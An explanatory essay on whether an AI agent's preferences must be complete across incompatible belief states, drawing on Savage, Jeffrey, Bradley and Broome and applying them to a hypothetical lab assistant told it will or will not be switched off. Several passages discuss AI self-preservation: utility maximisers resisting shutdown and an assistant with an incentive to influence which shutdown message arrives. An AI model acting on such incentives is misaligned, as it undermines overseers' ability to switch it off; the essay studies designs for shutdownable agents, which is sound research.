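# Must an AI's preferences be comparable across incompatible belief states?

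## What does completeness demand, and which comparisons are in dispute?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and values. An agent is anything that can weigh options and act on the result, whether a person or a computer program. Preferences are comparisons between two options. The standard version of the theory includes an axiom called completeness, which requires that, for any two options, the agent prefer one, prefer the other, or be indifferent between them.

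Completeness requires an agent to rank even pairs of options that no decision could ever offer together. For example, one option may be available only when the agent believes something, and the other only when it believes the opposite. Doubts about the axiom go back to the 1950s. They have recently gained practical importance because some researchers want to build AI agents that deliberately leave certain options unranked.

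### Indifference and gaps

An agent weakly prefers X to Y, written X ≽ Y, when it holds X to be at least as good as Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines two further relations from weak preference. The agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. It is indifferent, written X ~ Y, when both hold. When neither holds, the agent has what philosophers call a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

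A gap looks much like indifference from the outside, since in both cases the agent has no strict preference and may pick either option if forced to choose. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, distinguishes them with two examples in the 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems*. In the first, an agent has no preference between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. If a dollar is added to one pot, the agent prefers that pot, so it was indifferent before. In the second, the agent chooses between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. It may again have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg might well not make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference, it has a gap. A small improvement to one option, such as the extra dollar, is called a sweetening, and a small worsening is called a souring.

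The test depends on transitivity, the axiom that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Suppose the agent is indifferent between X and Y, and let X⁺ be a sweetened version of X, so that X⁺ ≻ X. Since X⁺ ≽ X and X ≽ Y, transitivity gives X⁺ ≽ Y. If Y ≽ X⁺ also held, then X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X⁺ would give X ≽ X⁺, which contradicts X⁺ ≻ X. So the agent strictly prefers X⁺ to Y. It follows that if an agent with transitive preferences has no preference between X⁺ and Y, it is not indifferent between X and Y.

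One sweetening that leaves the agent still without a preference is therefore enough to establish a gap, but no number of sweetenings that produce a preference quite establishes indifference, because a smaller bonus might have failed to produce one. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed a version of this problem in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). He proposed attaching an "arbitrarily small bonus" to one option, then complained that the test assumes the tester already knows what counts as small. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, avoids the difficulty by considering every possible sweetening and souring. The agent is indifferent if its lack of preference gives way to *all* of them, and has a gap if the lack of preference survives *some* of them.

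Gaps are ordinary. Thornley describes a customer who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with chips to plain mint. No assignment of numbers can represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same value as both mints, which must have different values. A large enough change can still produce a preference, since the customer prefers pistachio to mint with raisins. Thornley calls such preferences locally incomplete, and contrasts them with globally incomplete ones, in which no improvement or worsening, however large, produces a preference.

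### What the axiom buys

Completeness and transitivity together put all the options in one line, with ties allowed. Expected utility theory attaches numbers to the line. If a lottery L yields outcome oᵢ with probability pᵢ, its expected utility is

EU(L) = Σ pᵢ u(oᵢ),

and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher figure. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit this formula, for some function u, if and only if they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity (roughly, no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another) and independence (mixing the same third lottery into two others leaves their order alone). The "only if" matters here. An agent with a single gap does not maximise expected utility for any u. Savage's theory and Richard Jeffrey's, which also recover the agent's probabilities from its preferences, begin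 from a complete ranking as well.

The founders of expected utility theory accepted completeness tentatively. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, quote von Neumann and Morgenstern accepting only "for the moment" the picture of a person whose preferences are "all-embracing and complete". Savage considered letting some pairs of options be incomparable. He conjectured that this would prove "a blind alley", but admitted that only an enthusiastic exploration could tell. Within a decade, Aumann (1962) explored the idea in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, which develops a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's without that axiom.

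*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) reports the usual defence of completeness, that "people, in the end, make choices". How much this proves depends on what a preference is. If preferences are just dispositions to choose, completeness follows almost automatically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, but if they are judgments about which option is better, an agent may not have reached one. Most philosophers take the second view, and many of them ask only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that the agent could fill any gaps without violating transitivity or any other requirement of rationality.

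### The laboratory assistant

Suppose a laboratory runs an AI assistant that is waiting for one of two messages. Message E says that the staff will switch it off tonight, which leaves it time either to write up its results (a) or to tidy its data (b). The other message says that it will run all week, in which case it can start a long experiment (c) or calibrate the instruments (d). The assistant trusts the messages completely, so after E it is certain that it will be off by tomorrow, and after the other message it is certain that it will not. A belief state is the agent's probabilities at a moment, given its evidence. These two belief states are incompatible because each assigns probability 1 to something the other rules out.

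Four options make six pairs. The assistant can face a and b in one decision, and c and d in another. The other four pairs (a with c, a with d, b with c, b with d) are cross-belief comparisons, meaning that the two options are available to the assistant only in incompatible belief states.

In option a, the assistant writes up its results on the last evening, knowing that it is the last evening. It could also write them up during the long week, but that would be a different option, with time left over for corrections and for the next job.

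Suppose the assistant prefers a to b and c to d. Completeness requires it to merge these two rankings into a single ranking of all four options. There are six ways to do this without ties, or thirteen if ties are allowed, and all thirteen lead to the same conduct: after E the assistant writes up, and after the other message it starts the experiment. The defence that agents must choose in the end does not obviously apply to the four extra comparisons (a with c, a with d, b with c, and b with d), because the assistant never has to choose between, say, a and c.

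The extra comparisons may still affect what the assistant does. If it can influence which message arrives, it has an incentive to secure the week when it ranks c above a, and the switch-off when it ranks a above c.

### Two neighbouring problems

Cross-belief comparisons are easy to confuse with comparisons between acts that the agent thinks impossible. After E, the assistant assigns zero probability to running all week. In Savage's theory, an act assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and an event is null when the outcomes that acts yield in it make no difference to any decision. Two acts that differ only in what they would yield during the week are therefore exactly tied after E. The assistant is indifferent between them, which satisfies completeness.

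The comparison of a with c is different. On the morning before the message, the assistant may think either option is as likely as not to become available. It knows only that they will not become available together. The comparison concerns the prospect that c offers to an assistant with a week ahead of it, not what c would be worth to an assistant that expects to be off by tomorrow. The confusion probably starts because the assistant considers c impossible once E arrives.

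Imprecise belief is a separate source of gaps. Suppose that after E the assistant cannot settle on a probability that anyone will read its write-up. It has a credal set, a set of probability functions that put the chance anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. Let a be worth 10 if someone reads the write-up and 0 otherwise, and let b be worth 4 either way. The expected utility of a runs from 2 to 7, so some functions favour a and others favour b. If the assistant prefers an option only when all the functions agree, it has a gap, and raising b to 4.5 does not close it. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau treats incomplete preferences as the foundation for models of imprecise probability.

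The assistant considers a and b on one menu and in one belief state. An agent with a credal set holds all the probability functions in it at the same time, even though they disagree. The messages, however, produce two belief states that the assistant never occupies at the same time, and its probabilities in each may be precise. An agent could have no imprecision and still lack a preference between a and c.

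### How the assumption reached AI

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, have traditionally expected advanced systems to behave like expected utility maximisers, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). They reasoned that an agent that violates the axioms will accept trades that leave it worse off by its own standards, and that a sufficiently capable agent will not go on doing so. Thornley traces the claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro. If advanced agents do maximise expected utility, they are likely to seek resources and resist shutdown, and aligning them becomes a matter of giving them the right utility function.

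Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorems people cite do not show that preferences must be complete. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes completeness as an axiom. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse in some respect and better in none, but it too assumes complete and transitive preferences. A commenter replied that English summaries of theorems always leave out some assumptions, and that others had already doubted whether coherence alone makes an AI goal-directed. By the end of the exchange, the two agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about how serious the omission had been.

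Others thought the axiom harmless. John Wentworth, in the 2018 post *Don't Get Distracted by the Boilerplate*, wrote that completeness is "really just there to keep the math clean". He argued that if an agent lacks a utility function over some neighbourhood of world-states, others can exploit it using those states alone. A forum thread, *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?*, began with someone who could not see how to compare a world where the only food is peach ice cream with a world where Shakespeare never existed. One reply was that an AI faced with the choice will do *something*. Another was that an agent only needs utilities over the states it has to decide between. These replies are reasonable, but they support only part of the axiom. They give reasons to compare a with b and c with d, but no reason to rank a against c.

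Some evidence from current language models appears to favour completeness. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs from a set of 500 described outcomes. Larger models were more decisive, which they interpreted as emerging completeness. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single utility ranking to each of seven newer models in each of four domains, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. But *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found inconsistencies too structured to be noise around one ranking. Mazeika and colleagues' prompt also accepts only "A" or "B", so a model with a preference gap must still pick one, and measuring decisiveness is not a sweetening test. Asking a model to compare two outcomes side by side also doesn't reproduce the assistant's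 situation, in which the two options are never available together.

### May an agent lack them, and should designers want it to?

Whether an agent can rationally lack cross-belief comparisons is a separate question from the engineering question of whether designers would gain from such an agent. The gap might be permissible but useful to no one, or it might be a defect by a philosopher's standards and still worth building in. The second possibility doesn't worry Thornley, who holds that if an agent can avoid bad trades by making a plan and sticking to it, it matters little whether some philosophers think that irrational.

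Thornley's own proposal, POST, is to train agents to have preferences only between courses of operation of the same length. The assistant would then have no preference in any of the four cross-belief pairs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see two possible benefits in incomplete preferences more generally. People's own preferences have gaps, and a system that leaves those gaps open may be less likely to steer people towards outcomes they have not yet decided they want. Incomplete preferences might also help with shutdown, which many utility maximisers have reason to avoid. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further and treats incomplete preferences as necessary.

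*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives a reason for doubt. Arguments that shutdown is a hard problem assume that the agent is indifferent, other things equal, to whether it has tried to manipulate the shutdown button, but an agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent. If it isn't, such an assistant could rank all six pairs, put c well above a, and still leave the messages alone.

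## Why do the standard theorems rank acts that nobody could choose?

Savage's theorem is the best-known attempt to derive an agent's beliefs and values from its preferences alone. One choice can't reveal both, because someone who turns down a bet may think it unlikely to pay or may not care about the prize. Savage separated belief from value by having the agent compare a great many acts, including some that nobody could perform. These comparisons include cross-belief ones.

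### States, outcomes and acts

In Savage's framework, a state specifies everything outside the agent's control that affects the result. An outcome is a result described in every respect the agent cares about. An act assigns an outcome to each state. In Savage's example, a cook finishing an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Throwing it away gives a five-egg omelet either way. Breaking it into a saucer first protects the omelet but leaves a saucer to wash.

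The cook has three acts to choose from, but the theorem requires a ranking of every function from states to outcomes, whether or not anyone could carry it out. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) lists this as an additional axiom, the "rectangular field" assumption, because so much of the theorem depends on it.

The laboratory assistant example shows how quickly the number of acts grows. Suppose the assistant either does its main job or does nothing. If it will be off by tomorrow, its main job is the write-up, which survives only if the storage works. If it has the whole week, its main job is the long experiment, which succeeds only if the samples are sound. There are then four states and three outcomes (a last-evening write-up, a finished experiment, or nothing). An act assigns one of the three outcomes to each of the four states, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 acts,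 of which the assistant could perform only four.

| What the assistant does | Off tonight, storage works | Off tonight, storage fails | All week, samples sound | All week, samples spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main job after either message | write-up | nothing | experiment | nothing |
| Main job only if off tonight | write-up | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Main job only if on all week | nothing | nothing | experiment | nothing |
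| Never does its main job | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |

The other 77 acts include finishing a week-long experiment in one evening and producing a last-evening write-up in the middle of a long week. Completeness requires the assistant to rank all 3,240 pairs of the 81 acts, although it could perform both acts in only six of those pairs.

### What the impossible acts do in the proof

Savage ranks outcomes using constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state, so the agent's beliefs don't affect the ranking. The agent prefers outcome x to outcome y if it prefers "x whatever happens" to "y whatever happens". To rank the write-up against the experiment, the assistant has to rank "a last-evening write-up whatever happens" against "a finished experiment whatever happens", though it couldn't perform either act. This is the comparison of a with c from the previous section, and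 Savage needs it before his proof derives any probabilities.

An agent's choices between bets then reveal its probabilities. Suppose the agent prefers x to y. If it also prefers "x if A, otherwise y" to "x if B, otherwise y", it must think A more probable than B. One of Savage's axioms ensures that this comparison of A and B doesn't depend on which prizes x and y are. To find out whether the assistant thinks it more likely to be off tonight than to run all week, we could offer it a choice between a bet that gives it a last-evening write-up if it will be off tonight and a bet that gives it the same write-up if it will run all week. The second bet is impossible, because tonight isn't the assistant's last evening if it will run all week.

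Other axioms let the proof treat each state separately. By the sure-thing principle, if two acts agree outside some event, their ranking depends only on what they yield inside it. State independence requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same order whatever event it considers, null events aside. To get from "more probable" to actual numbers, Savage also assumes that if the agent prefers one act to another, it can divide the states so finely that changing either act on any one piece leaves the preference intact. Only an infinite set of states allows this, so the four-state example illustrates what the theorem ranks but can't satisfy all its axioms. (Adding an endless series of coin tosses to the states would help.) Once the agent has numerical probabilities, each act with finitely many outcomes corresponds to a lottery, and Savage can apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The result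 is that

f ≽ g if and only if Σ P(s) u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) u(g(s)).

The four acts that the assistant can perform are not enough for the proof, because their ranking doesn't determine whether the write-up or the experiment is better. Let "nothing" have utility 0. The ranking of the four acts then depends on just two products. One is the probability that the assistant is off tonight with working storage, times the utility of the write-up. The other is the probability that it runs all week with sound samples, times the utility of the experiment. If the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2 and the utilities are 1 and 3, the products are 0.4 and 0.6. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3 and the utilities are 4 and 2, the products don't change, so all six comparisons between the acts come out the same. But the experiment is worth three times as much as the write-up in the first case and half as much in the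 second. Savage's theory uses the ranking of the impossible acts to determine which outcome is better.

Even a ranking of all 81 acts would not quite determine the assistant's beliefs. Bradley points out that an agent who maximises expected utility with one set of probabilities also does so with equal probabilities for every state, if its utilities can vary between states to compensate. Savage gets a unique probability function only by choosing to represent each outcome as equally valuable in every state, and his axioms don't require that choice.

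### Objections to the impossible acts

Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage in 1971. Savage replied that impossible acts "serve something like construction lines in geometry", and that an act need not be available for someone to say whether it would be attractive. The second point has some merit, since people often have views about things they can't have. The analogy with geometry is weaker, because a construction line helps to prove something already true of the figure, whereas in the assistant's case the impossible acts add a ranking of two outcomes that its possible acts leave open.

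Bradley answers Savage with a case about life insurance. The value of a payout to the buyer depends on whether the buyer is alive, so Savage would have the buyer describe the outcome more fully, as "paid and dead". But the rectangular field then includes an act that yields "paid and dead" in states where the buyer is alive. Even if the buyer could form a preference about such an act, Bradley sees no reason for rationality to require that preference to stay the same in states where the buyer is dead.

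The case shows a conflict between two of Savage's assumptions, state independence and the rectangular field. If the agent describes outcomes loosely, their value depends on the state, which violates state independence. If it describes them in full, they can't occur in every state, so the rectangular field includes many impossible acts. The assistant faces the same difficulty. "A write-up" could occur in any week, but its value depends on whether there is time left for corrections. Specifying "a write-up on the last evening" settles the value, but that outcome can't occur in a long week.

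The mathematician Ethan Bolker objected that it is unreasonable to ask a decision maker for preferences about "events or lotteries he feels cannot occur". The forum post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* quotes him and gives the example of an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. An agent might think both disasters possible and still find it absurd that anything it did could make them depend on the weather. Bolker's objection therefore applies to impossible connections between states and outcomes as well as to impossible outcomes.

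Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, shows that the problem remains even with more careful modelling. Schipper starts from the economist Kenneth Arrow's definition of a state as a description so complete that anyone who knew it would know the consequences of every action. Suppose there are two actions, owning a firm and not owning it, and two outcomes, $100 and $0. There are then four states: both actions pay $100, only owning does, only not owning does, or neither does. An act assigns one of the two outcomes to each state, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 acts. An act is incoherent if it assigns to some state an outcome that no action produces there. For example, "$100 whatever happens" assigns $100 to the state in which neither action pays.

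Only four of the 16 acts are coherent, and none of them is constant, because one state rules out $100 and another rules out $0. (The assistant's example has one possible constant act, doing nothing, only because none of its four states guarantees a success.) Adding actions or outcomes doesn't help, because it also adds states.

Schipper considers three repairs and finds each unsatisfactory. One is to keep only the states in which every outcome is available through some action, but this assumes, without evidence from the agent's choices, that the agent gives the other states zero probability. Another is to keep the incoherent acts and treat them like contracts that contain a contradiction. People do sign such contracts, but it is hard to tell what a choice between two of them reveals.

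The remaining repair is to rank only coherent acts. This leaves far fewer comparisons from which to infer beliefs, and it makes every state with a single possible outcome null, whatever the agent believes. Treating such states as null is harmless under expected utility but not under some rival rules. For example, an agent might have two probability functions and judge each act by the lower of its two expected values. Act f pays $132, $0 and −$36 in three states, and act g pays $36, $60 and −$36. One probability function gives each state 1/3, and the other gives them 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The lower expected value is 24 for f and 20 for g, so the agent chooses f. If we drop the third state, where f and g pay the same, and rescale the probabilities, the lower values become 44 for f and 48 for g, so the agent chooses g.

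James Joyce, a philosopher who defends causal decision theory, classes both disputed assumptions, the rectangular field and completeness, as structural, meaning that they are there to make the mathematics work. Bradley agrees that neither is a condition of rationality. If that is right, Savage's theorem doesn't apply to an agent that declines to rank impossible acts, but the agent isn't irrational for declining.

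### Two constant acts instead of all of them

Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, show that much of Savage's theory holds with far fewer impossible acts. Savage needs a constant act for every outcome. In the egg example, this includes an act that makes a good six-egg omelet out of five good eggs and a rotten one. Gaifman and Liu grant that the cook could imagine this, but object that the cook must weigh it alongside real possibilities. They need only two constant acts, as long as the agent isn't indifferent between them and each act has finitely many outcomes.

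Suppose a sponsor could pay the laboratory a grant in any state, and the assistant values the grant equally in all of them. Then "the grant whatever happens" and "no grant whatever happens" are two possible constant acts. Let the grant have utility 1 and no grant have utility 0. The assistant's preferences among bets that pay the grant reveal its probabilities, much as in Savage's proof.

To find the utility of the write-up, suppose there is a 0.4 probability that the assistant is off tonight and the storage works. The assistant chooses between the write-up in that event and the grant in only part of it, with coin tosses deciding which part. If the assistant is indifferent when the part has probability 0.2, the write-up has utility 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If the same procedure gives the experiment a utility of 0.8, the experiment ranks above the write-up, and the assistant has not had to consider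 an impossible act.

So a can be compared with c without relying on impossibilities, by using something that is available in both belief states and worth the same in each, such as the grant. The procedure still depends on completeness. If the assistant can't compare the write-up with any middling chance of the grant, there is no point of indifference and the write-up gets no utility. The grant must also keep its value from state to state, which is doubtful if the laboratory would spend it on the assistant's next experiment.

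Some acts that nobody could perform also remain. Gaifman and Liu, like Savage, let the agent combine any two acts into a new one that follows the first if an event occurs and the second if it doesn't. For example, the cook could break the egg into the bowl if it's good and throw it away if it's rotten. This act would give the best omelet available in each state with no saucer to wash. It is coherent in Schipper's sense, but the cook can't perform it without knowing whether the egg is good. And in Schipper's own state space every constant act is incoherent, including the two that Gaifman and Liu still need. They defend the limit to finitely many outcomes by arguing that a theory of decision only has to handle choices among finitely many options with finitely many outcomes.

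### Ranking propositions instead of acts

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and Bolker avoided the problem by changing what the agent ranks. In their theory, the agent ranks propositions, and preferring A to B means preferring that A be true rather than that B be true. States, outcomes and acts are all propositions, and an act is one that the agent can make true at will. Bradley explains that Jeffrey wanted to exclude acts that conflict with the agent's view of what causes what. Someone waiting for a bus may believe that taking it will get them to their destination early in light traffic and late in heavy traffic. They needn't also rank an act that gets them there late in light traffic and early in heavy traffic.

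The central axiom is averaging. Let A and B be propositions that can't both be true. If the agent prefers A to B, then it prefers A to "A or B", and "A or B" to B. If it is indifferent between A and B, it is indifferent between each of them and "A or B". The numerical version gives the desirability of a disjunction as

des(A or B) = [P(A) des(A) + P(B) des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose A and B are incompatible, A has probability 0.2 and desirability 10, and B has probability 0.3 and desirability 0. The desirability of "A or B" is their probability-weighted average, (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0)/(0.2 + 0.3) = 2/0.5 = 4. This is closer to B's desirability than to A's because B is more probable. We get the same result by writing desirability as a ratio, des(X) = v(X)/P(X), where v, like probability, adds up over incompatible propositions. Here v(A) = 2 and v(B) = 0, so v(A or B) = 2 and des(A or B) =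 2/0.5 = 4.

A further axiom, impartiality, takes the place of Savage's bets. Konek (2024), in *Bringing philosophy and IP into conversation*, illustrates it with coloured prizes. Blue and red pay nothing, while green and brown pay £100. If blue is less probable than red, learning "blue or green" is better news than learning "red or green", because it makes green more likely. If the two pieces of news are equally good, blue and red must be equally probable. Impartiality requires this verdict to stay the same when brown, or any other incompatible proposition, replaces green. The theory does not yield unique probabilities without further assumptions.

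The assistant no longer has to rank "a finished experiment in every state", since it considers that proposition impossible. But on the morning before the message arrives, it considers both "E and a" and "not-E and c" possible, so both are among the propositions it ranks. Because the standard Jeffrey–Bolker axioms include completeness, the assistant must still rank writing up on its last evening against starting the experiment in a long week.

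The assistant escapes this demand only once it has read the message. Events with probability zero drop out of the ranking, so after E the assistant has no preferences about the long week. In the discussion under *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a reader asked about incomplete preferences and learned that one can weaken the axioms and still have agents rank propositions, so ranking propositions instead of acts does not by itself require complete preferences.

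Jeffrey's theory has problems of its own. Since "E and a" mentions something the assistant may do, the assistant needs a probability for its own act. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, finds this absurd. An agent offered a bet on what it will do can decide to win it, so its beliefs can't be inferred from its readiness to bet. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, replies that people can predict their own choices even while making them. Someone who usually picks coffee can be fairly confident of picking it again. This example is convincing, but Elliott also notes that Jeffrey's preferences are closer to desires than to dispositions to choose, which makes them harder to infer from an agent's behaviour. If no choice could reveal a preference, one may doubt whether it is a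 preference at all.

### Theories that compare across conditions openly

In Jeffrey's theory, the comparison of a with c follows from a general demand to rank propositions. Two other theories take such comparisons as basic. R. Duncan Luce and David Krantz published one in 1971. As Spohn explains, they wanted to drop Savage's requirement that every act have an outcome in every state, because an act can rule some events out. For example, someone who takes the plane can't have a car crash on the way. Luce and Krantz therefore define an act only on the event in which it applies. Writing up given E is one such conditional act, and starting the experiment given not-E is another. Their preference relation compares conditional acts directly, even when their conditions exclude each other.

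Luce and Krantz also allow an agent to join conditional acts whose conditions can't both hold. If f applies given A and g applies given B, the value of the joined act is

u(f given A, g given B) = P(A | A or B) u(f given A) + P(B | A or B) u(g given B).

This is the same kind of average as Jeffrey's, but its inputs are the utility of writing up given E and the utility of the experiment given not-E, both on a single scale.

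Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) reaches a similar point from a different direction. According to Konek, Joyce's preference relation ranks pairs, each consisting of a proposition and a condition the agent supposes to be true. The agent values an act by supposing that it performs the act and averaging over what would then happen, so comparing two acts always means comparing values under two incompatible suppositions. This is unobjectionable when the assistant chooses between a and b after E, because it makes both suppositions from one belief state and could perform either act. A complete ranking of the pairs must also compare "a, supposing E" with "c, supposing not-E".

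Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, denies that such comparisons are preferences. A walker standing in one spot can compare how high one hill will look from a first valley with how high another will look from a second. This is a single judgment from a fixed point. If the walker instead judges the first hill's height from within the first valley and the second hill's height from within the second, comparing the results means comparing judgments made from two places. Bradley accepts that people may be able to do this, but holds that preferences compare possible features of the world in the light of the agent's current beliefs, and "c relative to not-E" is not a feature of the world.

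In Bradley's own theory, the agent ranks conditional prospects, such as "if E, then a", from its present standpoint. The value of this prospect is the probability of E multiplied by how much better "E and a" is than E alone. An assistant can therefore rank "if E, then a" above "if not-E, then c" even though it ranks "not-E and c" above "E and a". Suppose E and not-E are equally probable, with desirabilities −4 and 4. Let "E and a" have desirability −1 and "not-E and c" have 5, so that "not-E and c" is better as news. Then "if E, then a" is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, while "if not-E, then c" is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An assistant with these values would rather have the long week and run the experiment, but if it could guarantee only one of the two jobs in advance, it would guarantee the write-up.

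## Can there be a preference that no choice could reveal?

Bradley doubts whether comparisons across conditions are preferences at all, and the answer depends on what a preference is. On one account, it is a disposition to choose. On another, it is a judgment that one option is better, which explains the agent's choice when there is one. The two accounts rarely differ in ordinary cases, such as choosing between ice creams, but they do differ for pairs of options that no decision could contain, such as the assistant's last-evening write-up (a) and its week-long experiment (c).

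Savage explained preference roughly as what a person would do if required to decide. *Consequences of comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2021) states this idea as a definition, on which an agent prefers x to y if and only if it is disposed to choose x when given a choice between x and y. The usual argument that this makes preferences complete is that the agent must choose something, but the assistant never has to choose between a and c. To ask which it would pick, we have to imagine it certain both that tonight is its last evening and that it has a week ahead. Its actual dispositions don't seem to settle which it would pick, so on this account it probably has no preference between them.

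An engineer could try to create the missing choice by letting the assistant decide, on the morning before the message, which message arrives. If it picked the long week and then ran the experiment, the engineer might infer that it prefers c to a. However, the offer may change the options. In a, the assistant writes up its results after the staff decide to switch it off. Under the engineer's offer, it would write them up after arranging its own switch-off. If the assistant cares who makes that decision, its choice reveals a preference between two new options rather than between a and c.

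The dispositional account doesn't guarantee complete preferences even for ordinary pairs. As Dorr and colleagues point out, someone could reliably choose a sweetened x over plain x but have no settled disposition when choosing between either of them and y. They also doubt that any ordinary sense of "prefer" is so closely tied to behaviour, since philosophers of mind gave up defining mental states in terms of behaviour around 1960.

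The judgment account allows preferences that no choice could reveal. A person can think a happy childhood better than a comfortable old age, though nobody gets to choose between them. Similarly, the assistant could judge c better than a. But it might also have made no judgment, or be sure that one of the two is better without having judged which.

### Maurice's two ways of staying at home

The philosopher John Broome devised a case in which an agent's consistency depends on a preference that no choice could reveal. It appears in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, and he developed the argument in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). Maurice chooses between pairs of holidays. He chooses staying home over visiting Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying home. These preferences seem to form a cycle, which transitivity forbids.

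Maurice has an explanation. As Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, tells the story, Maurice would look like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering. He wouldn't if he had only turned down Rome. So he distinguishes staying at home when the alternative is Rome (Hᵣ) from staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering (Hₘ). With R for Rome and M for mountaineering, his preferences are

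Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ,

and the circle is gone.

These four options make six pairs, but Maurice can face only three of them: Hᵣ with R, R with M, and M with Hₘ. He can't choose between Hᵣ and M, because once mountaineering is on offer, staying at home is Hₘ. Similarly, he can't choose between R and Hₘ, or between the two versions of home. Broome calls preferences between such pairs non-practical. Transitivity requires Maurice to have all three non-practical preferences, including one for Hᵣ over Hₘ. If he doesn't have that preference, splitting "home" in two hasn't made him consistent.

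Broome uses the case to argue against a view he calls moderate Humeanism, after David Hume. A Humean holds that no preference is irrational on its own, even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as intransitive ones, while an extreme Humean does not.

Broome argues that if Maurice may split his options, so may everyone else. Someone who chooses in a circle for no reason can then describe each option by what else was on offer. The three menus now contain six different options, none of which appears on more than one menu. Transitivity applies only when two preferences have an option in common, so it no longer rules out any pattern of choices.

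To prevent this, Broome suggests two possible rules. One treats two options as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The other lets people split options as finely as they like, but requires them to be indifferent between two versions unless there is such a difference. If avoiding cowardice isn't a good reason for Maurice to prefer Hᵣ to Hₘ, the first rule treats these two versions of home as the same option and the second requires him to be indifferent between them. Under either rule, his preferences then violate transitivity.

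A Humean can't accept either rule, because each makes a single preference irrational on its own (preferring Hᵣ to Hₘ for no good reason). The Humean can still require practical and non-practical preferences to be transitive when taken together, but whatever a person chooses, some set of non-practical preferences will meet that requirement. Broome concludes that the Humean has to accept that "rationality does not constrain practical preferences", and that the moderate position therefore reduces to the extreme one.

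### Dreier's reply

James Dreier, who finds Humeanism attractive, answered Broome in *Rational preference* (1996). As Mamou reports it, his main reply is that people can't acquire a non-practical preference just by redescribing their options. We can ask Maurice whether he picks mountaineering over home because he cares how it relates to that alternative. If he hadn't noticed the circle in his preferences, or had noticed and didn't care, he is irrational. If he does care, he should prefer Hᵣ to M when he imagines the comparison, and Dreier thinks that preference is enough to justify his choices.

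Mamou objects with two variants of the case. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice but for different reasons. She picks mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. She picks home over Rome because being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, but she has no preference for Hᵣ over M, so passing Dreier's test isn't necessary. Alanis is like Mauricette except that she prefers Hᵣ to M. She passes the test, but that preference doesn't explain her circular choices, so passing isn't sufficient either.

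These cases mainly show that Dreier's test uses the wrong pair, so it would be unfair to him to treat them as fatal.

Mauricette's special attitude concerns Rome, so Rome is the option to split. She then ranks Rome when the alternative is mountaineering first, mountaineering second, home third, and Rome when the alternative is home last. The preference in question is between the two versions of Rome, and both she and Alanis have it. Mamou anticipates a wider test of this kind and objects that Maurice would have to evaluate many impractical pairs before he could call himself rational. That is a good objection to using the test routinely, but Maurice can have a preference without having checked for it.

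### Why the assistant's case is different

If Dreier is right, whether an agent is rational can depend on a preference that no choice could reveal. That doesn't mean the assistant needs a preference between a and c. Rome and mountaineering are each on two of Maurice's menus, and transitivity links Hᵣ to Hₘ through these shared options. The assistant chooses between a and b after message E, and between c and d after the other message. These menus have no option in common, so transitivity doesn't link a to c, and only completeness requires the assistant to compare them.

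Broome's rules permit keeping the menus separate, although doing so may look like the trick that worried him, because the assistant could write up its results in either week. A write-up that leaves time for corrections is better than one that doesn't, so the assistant has a good reason to prefer it.

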